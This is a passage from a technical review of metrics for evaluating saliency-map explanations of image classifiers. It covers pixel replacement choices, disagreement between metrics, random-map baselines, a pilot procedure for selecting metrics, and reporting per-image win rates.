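Replacing pixels with black and replacing them with random colours test different things, so the results may differ. That doesn't justify publishing one of these results as "the faithfulness" of a method, since few people want to know how a network responds to a picture of a dog partly covered in random colours.

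Low reliability between images may not mean that a metric is faulty, because one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied with the class of the image, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* found that the methods had trouble with different mosaics. For the cats and cars, the correlations between methods were mostly close to zero and all below 0.6. Either an imprecise metric or a precise metric applied to methods with different strengths would produce such results, and only images with known answers could show which was the cause.

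On balance, metrics from different families can be expected to disagree. Disagreement within the faithfulness family is partly real and partly due to unfamiliar inputs, in unknown proportions. The correlation studies all date from 2024 or earlier and mostly use convolutional networks, so they are a poor guide to vision transformers. Deng and colleagues' review suggests that the question was still open in 2025.

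### What to report

Tomsett and colleagues, Gevaert and colleagues, and Stassin and colleagues all include maps that are not explanations in their comparisons, and this may be the easiest improvement to make. A random map gives a baseline for judging a score such as 0.4, and an edge detector shows whether a metric rewards outlines. If a pure gradient can't beat either, the metric gives no evidence in the gradient's favour, however it ranks against other methods.

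Tomsett and colleagues also advise developers of saliency methods not to rely on a single metric. But choosing several after seeing the results makes it easy to keep the flattering ones. Gevaert and colleagues propose a pilot study instead, and demonstrate it on ImageNet:

1. Run every candidate metric on a small sample, in their case 64 images.
2. Drop metrics with an α below 0.3.
3. Where metrics are strongly correlated, keep one of them, usually the one with the highest α.
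4. Compare every method with a random map on the full set of images.
5. Compare the few best methods with each other, image by image.

In their example, Grad-CAM beat a version of SHAP on most of the remaining metrics but did clearly worse on two, so the procedure narrowed the choice but did not settle it. The second step can let biased metrics through, because a metric that always favours blurry maps, or maps without negative scores, gets a high α from that bias. Checking the surviving metrics against dummy maps before the full study would catch some of these.

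Stassin and colleagues recommend computing every faithfulness metric with several replacement values, whereas Gevaert and colleagues would choose the most suitable value beforehand to save computation. Using several seems safer for ranking methods, because the evidence that the values are interchangeable comes from correlations across images. A researcher can combine the two approaches by naming one value in advance for the main result and reporting whether another changes the ranking.

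Tomsett and colleagues point out that earlier papers had reported only average scores, although scores varied widely between images. A confidence interval for the mean helps with small samples, such as the 116 breast scans. With 10,000 images, the interval becomes too narrow to see on a graph, and it still doesn't show how often one method beats another.

Gevaert and colleagues report the share of images on which each method wins. Their version of SHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over many baselines, so it needs much more computation than DeepLIFT. The two had very similar overall results, but SHAP won on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images for most metrics, while DeepLIFT won on the majority of MNIST images for almost all metrics.
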